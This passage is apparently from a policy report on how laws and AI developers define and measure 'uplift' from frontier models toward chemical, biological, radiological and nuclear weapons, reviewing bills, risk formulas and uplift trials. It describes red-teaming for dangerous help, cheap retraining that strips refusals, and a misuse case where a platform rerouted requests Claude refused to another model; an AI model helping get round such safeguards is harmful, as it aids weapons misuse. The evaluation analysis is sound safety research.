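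Regulators can best deal with small firms that adapt open-weight models by acting before the original release. Heim and Koessler want testers to fine-tune a model and apply other enhancements when they assess it, which would give some idea of what later users could make it do. The original developer would then be responsible for those foreseeable adaptations, if the regulator had authority over it.

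## What counts as meaningful uplift

If measured uplift is to decide which safeguards a developer must add, lawmakers have to define meaningful uplift. The definition must specify whose ability the model improves, on which task, against which baseline, by how much, and with what certainty. Changing any one of these can change whether a model's uplift counts as meaningful. For example, a chatbot might help biology students write better plans for growing a bacterium but do nothing for professional microbiologists. Even the students' uplift may disappear if the comparison group can use last year's chatbot, or if the students have to grow the bacterium and not just plan the work.

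Three American texts are attempts to put the idea into legal language. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on AI was in force until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the frontier AI law described earlier. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, with a text dated 22 July 2026.

| Choice | Executive Order 14110 | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
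|---|---|---|---|
| Whose ability | "Non-experts" for CBRN weapons; no particular user for cyber | No particular user | No particular user |
| Which task | Designing, synthesising, acquiring or using a CBRN weapon; automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws | Creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Developing or releasing a CBRN or cyber weapon |
| Which baseline | None stated | Public information from sources other than foundation models | The same, and the assistance must be "not publicly available" |
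| How much | "Substantially lowering the barrier of entry" | "Expert-level assistance" | Any assistance that is not publicly available |
| What certainty | The model has the ability or "could be easily modified" to have it | A "foreseeable and material risk" | A "foreseeable and material risk" |

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also set a minimum level of harm. To meet it, a model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Neither defines "material".

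Only the order dealt directly with safeguards. Its definition covered models with technical protections, and models that somebody could easily give the dangerous ability later. The reason, as Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) explained, is that retraining can easily stop a model from refusing dangerous tasks, and can cost as little as a few hundred dollars. The two later texts define a risk rather than an ability, so a developer could argue that strong safeguards leave no material risk to report. SB 53 limits that argument by requiring large developers to assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and then to apply safeguards based on the results.

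### Users and tasks

Of the three wordings, the order's is the closest to uplift because it concerns a change in what non-experts can do. "Expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help, whether or not the recipient can use it.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon staff and outside specialists, suggests how much this difference can matter. Non-experts wrote attack plans with or without a pre-release model, and specialists graded the results. The specialists rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 19 per cent of biological cases and 69 per cent of chemical ones, with the radiological and nuclear figures in between. All four figures were above the study's cut-off of 10 per cent, but the model materially improved the plans only in the radiological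 field. A regulator who relied on the words "expert-level assistance" alone might therefore have been concerned about all four fields, while one who relied on measured uplift might have been concerned only about the radiological one.

"Non-expert" also needs a definition. In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues required biology participants to have taken at least one college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related subject, and excluded anyone who had completed a degree in the field. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree. A biology graduate would count under Anthropic's threshold but be excluded from Amazon's study. This choice could affect the result considerably if people with some university biology gain more from a model than complete novices, as the review of biosecurity research cited earlier suggests.

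An average can hide large gains among the few people who matter most. If a model enables 5 out of 100 participants to succeed where they would have failed, and does nothing for the other 95, the average gain is only 5 percentage points. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, notes that research on misuse has to consider the worst case, a determined attacker, whereas ordinary research on AI assistance looks at typical users. A legal definition could set a limit for the most successful tenth of participants as well as for the average, although testers would need many more participants to measure gains in the top tenth.

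The task is just as open to interpretation. Gupta and colleagues define uplift as an improvement in a person's ability to "plan or execute" an attack, but nobody can ethically test execution in full, so the study measured plans. None of the three legal texts specifies whether better planning is enough.

The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons, for which the phrase "not publicly available" would exclude very little. A newly discovered software flaw is by definition not public, so almost any model that finds one and shows how to exploit it provides assistance that meets this test. The decision would therefore depend mostly on whether the harm could reach 50 casualties or $1 billion. The phrase is a more demanding test in biology, where much of the relevant information is already in print.

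### Public information and other models

Under both California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, catastrophic risk doesn't include the risk from information that is already public in a substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". The bill's exclusion comes almost word for word from the California law.

Without those words, each developer could use its competitors' models as an excuse. If one company released an open-weight model that gave detailed help with a dangerous laboratory method, a second company could release an equally helpful model six months later and say that its model's answers were already publicly available from the first. The exclusion rules out that defence because it doesn't count another company's model as a public source, though a textbook, journal article or website can still count.

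The bill may still allow the same defence, though. Its trigger is "assistance that is not publicly available", and it doesn't say where the public might get that assistance. The qualification about foundation models applies only to the exclusion, which covers information. The second company could therefore argue that its model gives no assistance the public lacks, since the first model is free to download. A court might reject this argument as contrary to the purpose of the exclusion, or accept it on the ground that Congress put the qualification in the exclusion and deliberately left it out of the trigger. Adding the qualification to the trigger would remove the doubt. California's law doesn't have this problem, because its "expert-level" standard doesn't depend on what is publicly available.

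The difference between information and assistance also matters for the exclusion. A developer might show that every fact in a model's answer has been published. But a novice who is stuck may gain most when the model selects the right facts, puts them in order and applies them to the problem, which no paper does. The requirement of a "substantially similar form" probably keeps such an answer covered by the law, since 50 scattered papers are not much like a set of instructions. Stating this explicitly would be safer, because the exclusion could otherwise exempt much of what the rule is meant to cover.

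Even a baseline without AI is hard to preserve, because people post model-written text on ordinary websites and many search engines now put an AI-written summary above their results. Gupta and colleagues gave their comparison group a traditional search engine, which helps isolate the effect of AI but increasingly differs from what people use.

### Ten small steps

If developers may use existing models as the baseline, a series of small increases can add up to a large one that no test ever detects. Suppose that each new release makes a novice 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the release before. After ten releases the total increase is

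1.2^10 ≈ 6.2 times

Suppose each release of a model multiplies a novice's chance of success by 1.2. A novice who began with a 10 per cent chance would have about a 62 per cent chance after ten releases. If the limit is 2 times a fixed baseline, the fourth release would exceed it, at about 2.1 times. If the baseline resets with every release, each test gives a result of 1.2 times and no release exceeds the limit.

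Real increases would be uneven, and success rates cannot go above 100 per cent. But the problem arises whenever each increase is below the limit and the total increase is above it, whether or not the rate is constant.

There is still a reasonable case for a moving baseline. If an open-weight model already gives novices the same help, withholding a new model does little to protect anyone and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says it is unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company should count its own or only its competitors'. The paper also warns that if companies could count the models they expect competitors to release, each might act recklessly because it expects the others to. Two companies that released equally dangerous models in the same week could each claim to have added no risk, because the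 other's model would have made the same harm possible.

Some company policies already allow arguments of this kind. SaferAI's review of 12 companies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced a provision that lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. The reviewers point out that when one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. They also report the Frontier Model Forum's reply that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceeded with weaker safeguards.

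A fixed baseline is the right one for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because the danger to the public depends on the total increase in what attackers can do. Comparing the model with current ones helps in deciding how to respond. For example, if equivalent help is already free, spending on stronger defences may achieve more than restricting one more model.

A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and each year it becomes harder to find test participants who work as people did then. Over time, more ordinary models will also exceed a limit set against 2021. A regulator should expect this and review the duties it places on those models, but it should not move the baseline just because many models exceed the limit.

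### Ratios and percentage points

Researchers disagree about how to express the size of an uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio, U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it. They suggest studies should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. Gupta and colleagues use a difference. In their study, an increase is large enough if it is at least 10 per cent of the scale's range, or 10 percentage points for an estimated probability of success.

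Applying both limits to invented success rates gives opposite answers.

| Success without → with the model | Ratio | Gain in percentage points | Extra successes in 1,000 attempts | At least 5 times? | At least 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 5% | 5 | 4 | 40 | Yes | No |
| 40% → 60% | 1.5 | 20 | 200 | No | Yes |
| 0% → 2% | Infinite | 2 | 20 | Yes | No |

For estimating harm, the difference is usually the better measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks. But a difference can mislead when it concerns only one stage of an attack. In a multi-stage attack like the earlier example, raising one stage's chance of success from 5 to 15 per cent triples the overall chance, while the same 10-point gain from 50 to 60 per cent multiplies it by only 1.2.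 A ratio is therefore more informative for a single stage, and a difference for the whole attack.

Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio, like the one in the last row, as a warning that a model has made an impossible task possible, and would give it the highest level of scrutiny. In a small study, that warning could easily be false. If none of 20 people succeed without a model, the true success rate without it could still be as high as 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). A few successes in the group using the model would then look like a new ability when they might be due to chance.

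### How much proof

A test of uplift can flag a harmless model as dangerous or miss a dangerous one, and a rule that reduces one error tends to increase the other.

Gupta and colleagues compared the groups on many measures, and a material improvement on any one of them was enough to count. To avoid false alarms, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Without it, a study that compares 20 measures at the usual 5 per cent level will find, on average, one significant result by chance, even if the model has no effect. With it, each of the 20 results would need a p-value below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. They also required the improvement to appear both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised existing ones. The chemical results came close for revised plans but did not meet the test.

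Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, and that strict corrections for multiple comparisons, such as Bonferroni's, can hide real risks. They want researchers to report results with and without the correction, and they want studies to have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. Researchers who find no significant effect should not conclude that the model is safe unless they can also show that any effect is below a limit set in advance.

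The outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a study estimates an uplift of 1.3 times, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.4, and the legal limit is 2 times. The result is not statistically significant, because the range includes 1, which means no effect. But the range also includes values above 2. A regulator who had to prove that the model exceeds the limit would therefore fail, and so would a developer who had to prove that the model is below it.

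Vaccaro and colleagues have the stronger argument when the consequence is a temporary precaution, such as a filter that the developer can remove after a larger study. A regulator should need firmer evidence to impose a ban or a large fine. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use the phrase "foreseeable and material risk", which suggests that a developer may have duties before anyone has proof of uplift. But neither text sets out how likely a risk must be before it is material, or who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

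### What company frameworks leave undefined

California's law leaves developers to define their own thresholds, so any precision has to come from the companies. Stelling and colleagues found little precision when they scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

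Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less on numerical capability thresholds. Most frameworks used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying what would count as meaningful. No company stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity, and none scored above 10 per cent for setting measurable requirements for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

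These scores measure companies' written policies, and a company may be more careful in practice than its policy requires. The reviewers acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement and that SaferAI helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, one of those scored. They also scored the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded its major revision in February 2026. Even so, anyone can read the policies and confirm that the definitions are missing. Gupta and colleagues' definition of material uplift states its users, baseline and limits, which is evidence that a developer can be much more specific.

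### From tolerated harm to a capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how a company or regulator can set a principled capability threshold in three steps. First, it decides how much additional risk is acceptable. Second, it builds a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI model's abilities to actual harm. Third, it uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the acceptable amount, and sets the capability threshold at that level.

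A very simple risk model is enough to show how this works:

Added harm events per year = (1 − b) × N × (p1 − p0)

Here N is the number of attempted attacks per year. The chance that an attempt succeeds is p0 without the model and p1 with a version of the model that has no safeguards. Safeguards block a share b of the uplift, so b = 0.9 means they remove nine-tenths of it.

Take N = 100 and p0 = 0.001. Without the model, the expected number of successful attacks is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 per year, or one every ten years. Suppose that society will tolerate an increase of 0.01 per year, which is one extra attack per century. Without safeguards, the highest acceptable value of p1 follows from

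100 × (p1 − 0.001) = 0.01

so p1 = 0.0011, which is 1.1 times the original success rate. With safeguards that block 90 per cent of the uplift, the equation becomes

0.1 × 100 × (p1 − 0.001) = 0.01

and p1 = 0.002, or 2 times the original rate.

All these values are invented, but in a calculation like this, the acceptable level of ability depends on the safeguards, so a framework needs to specify the two together. The higher limit is only as reliable as the safeguards that justify it. If a new jailbreak reduced b from 0.9 to 0.5, a model at the 2-times limit would add 0.05 attacks per year, five times the tolerated amount.

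The formula also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, although it may rise as attacks become easier. If it rises from N0 to N1, the formula becomes

Added harm events per year = N1 × [p0 + (1 − b) × (p1 − p0)] − N0 × p0

A small rise in the number of attempts greatly reduces the acceptable uplift. With 105 attempts instead of 100, the highest acceptable uplift falls from 2 times to about 1.5 times, even if safeguards still block 90 per cent. With 110 attempts, the expected number of successful attacks is 110 × 0.001 = 0.11 even if the model gives no help, which uses up the whole tolerance. Above 110, no limit on uplift would be strict enough, and only better defences elsewhere could bring the risk back down.

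This version assumes that the new attackers are as competent as the old ones. People who were previously discouraged may well be less skilled or less committed, which would make the increase in harm smaller. But people may also be encouraged by what they believe a model can do, and a refusal might not stop them once they have started.

The next table shows how much the limit depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the tolerated increase at 0.01 attacks per year.

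| Assumption | Limit without safeguards | Limit with b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| Success rate without the model is ten times lower | 2 times | 11 times |
| Attempts are ten times more common | 1.01 times | 1.1 times |
| Attempts rise from 100 to 105 | 1.05 times | 1.5 times |
| Attempts rise from 100 to 110 | No uplift | No uplift |

### How much harm to tolerate

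How much added risk to tolerate is a political choice, and other industries offer limited guidance. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability varies between industries and countries from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, a factor of 100,000. Whatever the limit for all harm from AI, the limit for biological attacks alone should be stricter, because they are only part of the total.

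The FRONTIER Act has no fixed limit of this kind. Its standard for a developer's safeguards is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is sensible in principle, because a model that cures diseases may justify more risk than one that writes advertisements. But the developer will usually know more about the benefits than anyone else and has a strong incentive to estimate them generously, and a large enough estimate could justify almost any risk.

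Some safety regulators limit this problem by using two thresholds. A risk above the higher threshold is unacceptable, however much it would cost to reduce. If a risk falls between the two, the company must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. A similar upper limit in the FRONTIER Act would allow benefits to count, but not to justify a risk above that limit.

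### Numerical limits and expert judgement

The results in the table vary so much that writing a figure such as 2 times into a statute would be a mistake. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reaches a similar conclusion about risk estimates in general, because there is little data on past incidents and a company that knows the limit has a reason to produce an estimate just below it. The paper recommends that, until the estimates improve, risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them.

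Numbers make it harder to weaken a standard without anyone noticing. Google DeepMind's threshold for automating AI research once gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of its framework kept the word "substantially" but dropped the figure. OpenAI still has a numerical threshold in this area, which is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Numerical thresholds are easier to use for AI research than for biological attacks, because companies can measure the speed of their own research but nobody can observe the success rate of attacks in the same way.

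Experts can use their judgement to weigh evidence that doesn't fit a formula, such as a model's unusual skill at one difficult stage. But experts can disagree, and Vaccaro and colleagues cite substantial disagreement in biosecurity about how much risk AI adds. Judgement is also easier to skew in the developer's favour when the experts work for the developer.

Most numerical results in this field are built from judgements, so the choice between numbers and judgement is not a sharp one. Gupta and colleagues' scores are averages of ratings by specialists who did not know which plans had involved the model. If two raters differed by 3 or more points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 or more percentage points on a probability, the researchers brought in another rater. The 10 per cent cut-off for expert-level instruction also came from discussions with specialists. The figures are useful because the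 researchers fixed the procedure in advance and published it, so others can criticise or repeat it.

A number has few of these advantages if outsiders cannot see it. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which federal agencies use a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define the term, and gives 1 August as the deadline for doing so. Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders have to trust the agencies' judgement as much as if there were no number. The secrecy may still be justified, since a public test of offensive skills could help attackers or allow developers to train for it.

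A workable law would state the users, the task and a baseline without AI, and let a regulator set and revise the numerical limit. A model that exceeded the limit would need temporary safeguards and a closer assessment by independent experts, who would have to publish their reasons as far as security allowed. Setting the limit too low would then mean some extra testing for a developer, while setting it too high would delay a review that the experts could still begin on other evidence.

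## What uplift studies have measured

A legal limit on uplift is useful only if someone can measure uplift. Since 2024, researchers have tried to measure it in a few controlled trials, while developers have relied mostly on cheaper tests of the model alone and on the opinions of experts who try it out. Models have helped novices a great deal with biology questions answered at a computer, but showed no clear benefit in the one large laboratory trial.

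### How a controlled trial works

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same task and the same amount of time. They let one group also use a model. If people chose their own group, the more able or determined ones might prefer to have the model, and the researchers could not separate the model's effect from the effects of ability and determination. Random assignment tends to even out such differences if the groups are large enough.

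Grading should be blind to which group produced the work, because a grader who expects the model to help may unintentionally give its users higher marks. Participants, however, always know whether they have a model, and those without one may get discouraged sooner. Careful researchers also register their main outcome in advance so they cannot choose a favourable one afterwards.

### Early trials of planning

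The first trials tested written plans. In 2024 the research institute RAND published a trial in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a chatbot as well. Gupta and colleagues report that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the chatbots had made no difference, 64 per cent of such trials would still have shown a gap at least this large by chance. But the trial had too few teams to detect anything except a very large effect, and it used chatbots from the summer of 2023.

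OpenAI published a larger trial in January 2024, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because later models are much stronger.

Anthropic got a different result in 2025, when it tested how well people could plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. A plan can score well and still contain a fatal mistake, so this does not mean they were 2.53 times as likely to succeed. Trials in this period were also small, sometimes with only 8 to 10 participants (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Anthropic's result nevertheless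 contributed to its precautionary decision to give Opus 4 stricter protections.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of novices' hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience signed up for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying or had studied biological subjects.

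The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Firewalls kept the internet-only group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines.

The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which of the available materials they needed. Two couriers collected the samples, which were labelled with code names, and mixed the groups' samples together so the staff who assessed them could not tell who had used a model.

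| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main outcome) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| Core sequence, estimated from all the data | – | – | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, estimated from all the data | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

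The two groups differed by one person on the main outcome. The estimates in the last two rows come from a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. Hong and colleagues ran it because so few people had finished the core sequence. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

Other results also suggested a modest benefit. People with models finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group completed the step. The models seem to have helped most with getting started, for example by supplying step-by-step instructions.

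The models helped less with assembling DNA, often giving wrong sequences or recommending the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video shows what good technique looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

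The results offer some support for Brent and McKelvey's argument that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. However, the other two core tasks were much harder than expected for both groups, so hands-on skill remained a serious barrier in at least part of the work.

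### What the laboratory result can exclude

The trial makes a very large effect unlikely. The interval for the main outcome has an upper bound of 2.62, so the data do not fit well with a tripling of a novice's chance of completing the core sequence. They are compatible with a doubling, no effect, or a reduced chance. The result therefore would not have shown whether the models exceeded a legal limit set at a twofold increase.

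The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than planned. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would complete the core sequence, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Detecting a doubling from the actual 6.6 per cent to 13.2 per cent takes far more:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 320 people per group

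The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at 5 per cent significance, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, which is the probability of detecting the effect if it is real. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement and would need about 250 people per group. Under the two-sided formula, detecting an increase of 1.4 times would take roughly 1,600 people per group, or more than 3,000 people spending eight weeks in a laboratory.

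The effect on a longer process could be larger than the estimated 1.42 times per task. If a model multiplied the chance of success at each of three independent stages by 1.42, it would multiply the overall chance by 1.42³, or about 2.9. The trial provides no evidence of such compounding, since the estimate for the whole core sequence was only 1.32 times. But real attackers could take longer than eight weeks, and novices who get further in that time may be more likely to finish eventually.

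The trial also covered only part of an attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The result applies to novices who already have a working laboratory, and it does not show how much models help trained biologists.

### Biology on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains on tasks that people can do entirely at a computer. They gave 57 novices questions and programming problems from eight sets of biology tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5 per cent with the internet alone and just over 17 per cent with both the internet and models.

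The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracy rates is about 3.5. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so they rise faster than the chance itself. The design was also weaker than the laboratory trial's, because only the 47 participants who did the programming and long-form tasks were randomly assigned to a condition. The other 10 alternated between working with and without models.

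The exception was a long virology task, on which people with models scored 53 per cent and people without them 58 per cent. Both groups had received the most relevant scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed much of the models' advantage, because models could otherwise have helped people find the paper. The participants' instructions were accidentally incomplete, which makes this result less reliable than the others.

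The Virology Capabilities Test, the set of laboratory troubleshooting questions described earlier, makes it possible to compare novices, experts and models:

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% |
| Virologists without AI | About 22% |
| Novices with 2025 models | 27.7% |
| The leading model in early 2025, alone | 43.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5, alone, June 2026 | 56% |

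Novices with models did better than virologists but considerably worse than the leading model alone. Many novices tried to check the models' answers, and they may have rejected correct ones because they could not tell good advice from bad. A model's score when working alone is therefore a poor estimate of what a novice will achieve with it.

A model's score on troubleshooting questions is a poor estimate of how much it helps people succeed in the laboratory. The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had models about as strong as the leading one in early 2025. Those models scored roughly twice as high as virologists on troubleshooting questions, but the estimated improvement in laboratory success was 1.4-fold per task, and there may have been no improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be materially lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, but they acknowledge that their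 study could not test this because it was confined to digital tasks.

In the same study, 89.6 per cent of participants with access to models gave no sign of having trouble with safeguards. This is worrying, but it is weak evidence about safeguards in general because the participants were not trying to carry out an attack, and developers have added stronger filters since the models in the study came out.

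Other benchmarks test whether models can do the work themselves. *ABC-Bench* (2026) covers tasks that combine biology with programming, and the leading models match or exceed experts on it. The researchers also had OpenAI's o4-mini write and run a procedure that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. Clumsiness like that of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial matters less if a robot can do more of the handling.

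### The July 2026 criteria

Amazon's study of attack planning, which supplied the definition of material uplift discussed earlier, also proposes a complete set of criteria for deciding that a model has exceeded a CBRN threshold. Two of them concern the design of the study. The participants must be non-experts within stated limits of education, and the attack they plan must involve the main practical stages and aim to cause at least 100 casualties. The others concern the results, and Gupta and colleagues require a model to exceed all four:

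- **Material uplift:** the model improves plans enough to meet the definition described earlier.
- **Expert-level instruction:** specialists rate the model's teaching as equal to an expert's or better in at least 10 per cent of cases.
- **Technical instruction:** more than 70 per cent of the plans made with the model involved at least one piece of scientific or technical instruction from it.
- **Reliability:** the estimated chance that the plans would work exceeds a limit based on how often real attempts have succeeded in the past.

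The trial had 527 participants in four fields, divided into three groups. The first group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. The second group never used the model, and the third used it for all its planning. Four to six specialists graded each plan.

| Field | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Technical instruction | Reliability |
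|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiological | Exceeded | Exceeded (68%) | Exceeded (96%) | Exceeded |
| Chemical | Not exceeded | Exceeded (69%) | Exceeded (98%) | Exceeded in part |
| Nuclear | Not exceeded | Exceeded (26%) | Exceeded (97%) | Not exceeded |
| Biological | Not exceeded | Exceeded (19%) | Exceeded (96%) | Not exceeded |

The two criteria about instruction did not distinguish between the fields. The test for technical instruction checks for keywords, and almost any capable chatbot would pass it in a long conversation about science. In practice, the decision depended on material uplift and reliability. Future versions could probably drop the keyword test without losing much.

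After finding uplift in the radiological field, Amazon trained the model further to resist requests for such help and updated its content filters. In a second round of testing, the model no longer exceeded the criteria, which is good evidence that the safeguards worked under test conditions. But the first result is the relevant one for a threshold that refers to ability before safeguards.

The AI company Reflection collected much less evidence in the newest trial, published in its *Beam Model Technical Report* in November 2026. It asked a small number of novices to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either its new Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Participants had no laboratory, and graders checked their written protocols for 14 necessary elements. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices.

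This conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. Comparing two models can show which one helps more, but not whether both help much more than the internet does. Reflection itself cites the small sample and one participant's very unusual result, which are reasons to call the trial inconclusive. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### How Mythos 5 could provide uplift and stay below CB-2

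Developers usually have to decide about a new model before a large trial is possible, so their system cards, the reports that accompany new models, combine small trials with benchmarks and red-teaming. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from a model and then judge how useful it was. This is quick and can reveal weaknesses that a score would hide, but it often lacks a comparison group.

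In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model did not cross CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons.

The two findings are compatible because CB-2 requires a model to replace a world-leading specialist. A model that only makes an expert team faster and more likely to succeed provides uplift without crossing the threshold.

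The best evidence that Mythos 5 was close to the threshold came from an exercise on protecting rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. After 16 hours, two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist had produced better strategies than any team with one. Independent graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

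This result is striking but uncertain. Every team had the model, so the graders could only estimate how much time it saved. With three teams on each side, one unusually good generalist or one specialist having a bad day could have changed the result.

Mythos 5 also did well on a more objective test, which involved predicting the properties of unpublished RNA sequences and designing new ones. A biotechnology company had already given the task to 57 skilled people. The model's average prediction score was higher than the scores of 90 per cent of them, and one of its eight design attempts beat the best human's.

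Reviewers found that Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas they considered new, and that it tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones more likely to work. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued with the plan anyway. In a separate trial, five teams, each with a biologist, an operational specialist and an experienced user of language models, worked on catastrophic biological scenarios. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had at least one critical gap. A chemical trial with seven chemists who had the model and three who did not also found significant uplift, though the plans faced practical obstacles that the model could not solve.

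Anthropic said its decision on CB-2 was much less clear than it had been for previous models, and accepted that Mythos 5 might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. The wording of the threshold probably mattered a great deal, because it would have been harder to conclude from the same evidence that Mythos 5 fell below the earlier version of CB-2, which Anthropic had replaced two weeks before. A law covering any model that gives expert teams significant uplift would have applied to Mythos 5, based on Anthropic's own account.

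For known weapons, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1, as it had with earlier models, although it could not be fully confident. On one of the tests behind that decision, a long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable and the 0.81 scored by its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped details the marking scheme rewarded, and did not believe the model had become less capable.

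### Misuse outside the laboratory

Trials measure what people could do with a model, but there is much less evidence of what people have tried to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological work that could support weapons development. All five involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not Fable or Mythos.

In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer had built a system that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts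 in May, but the operator returned within days.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. In a third, a reseller's customers used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was on how a group of viruses evades the immune system. The other two cases concerned venoms and toxins.

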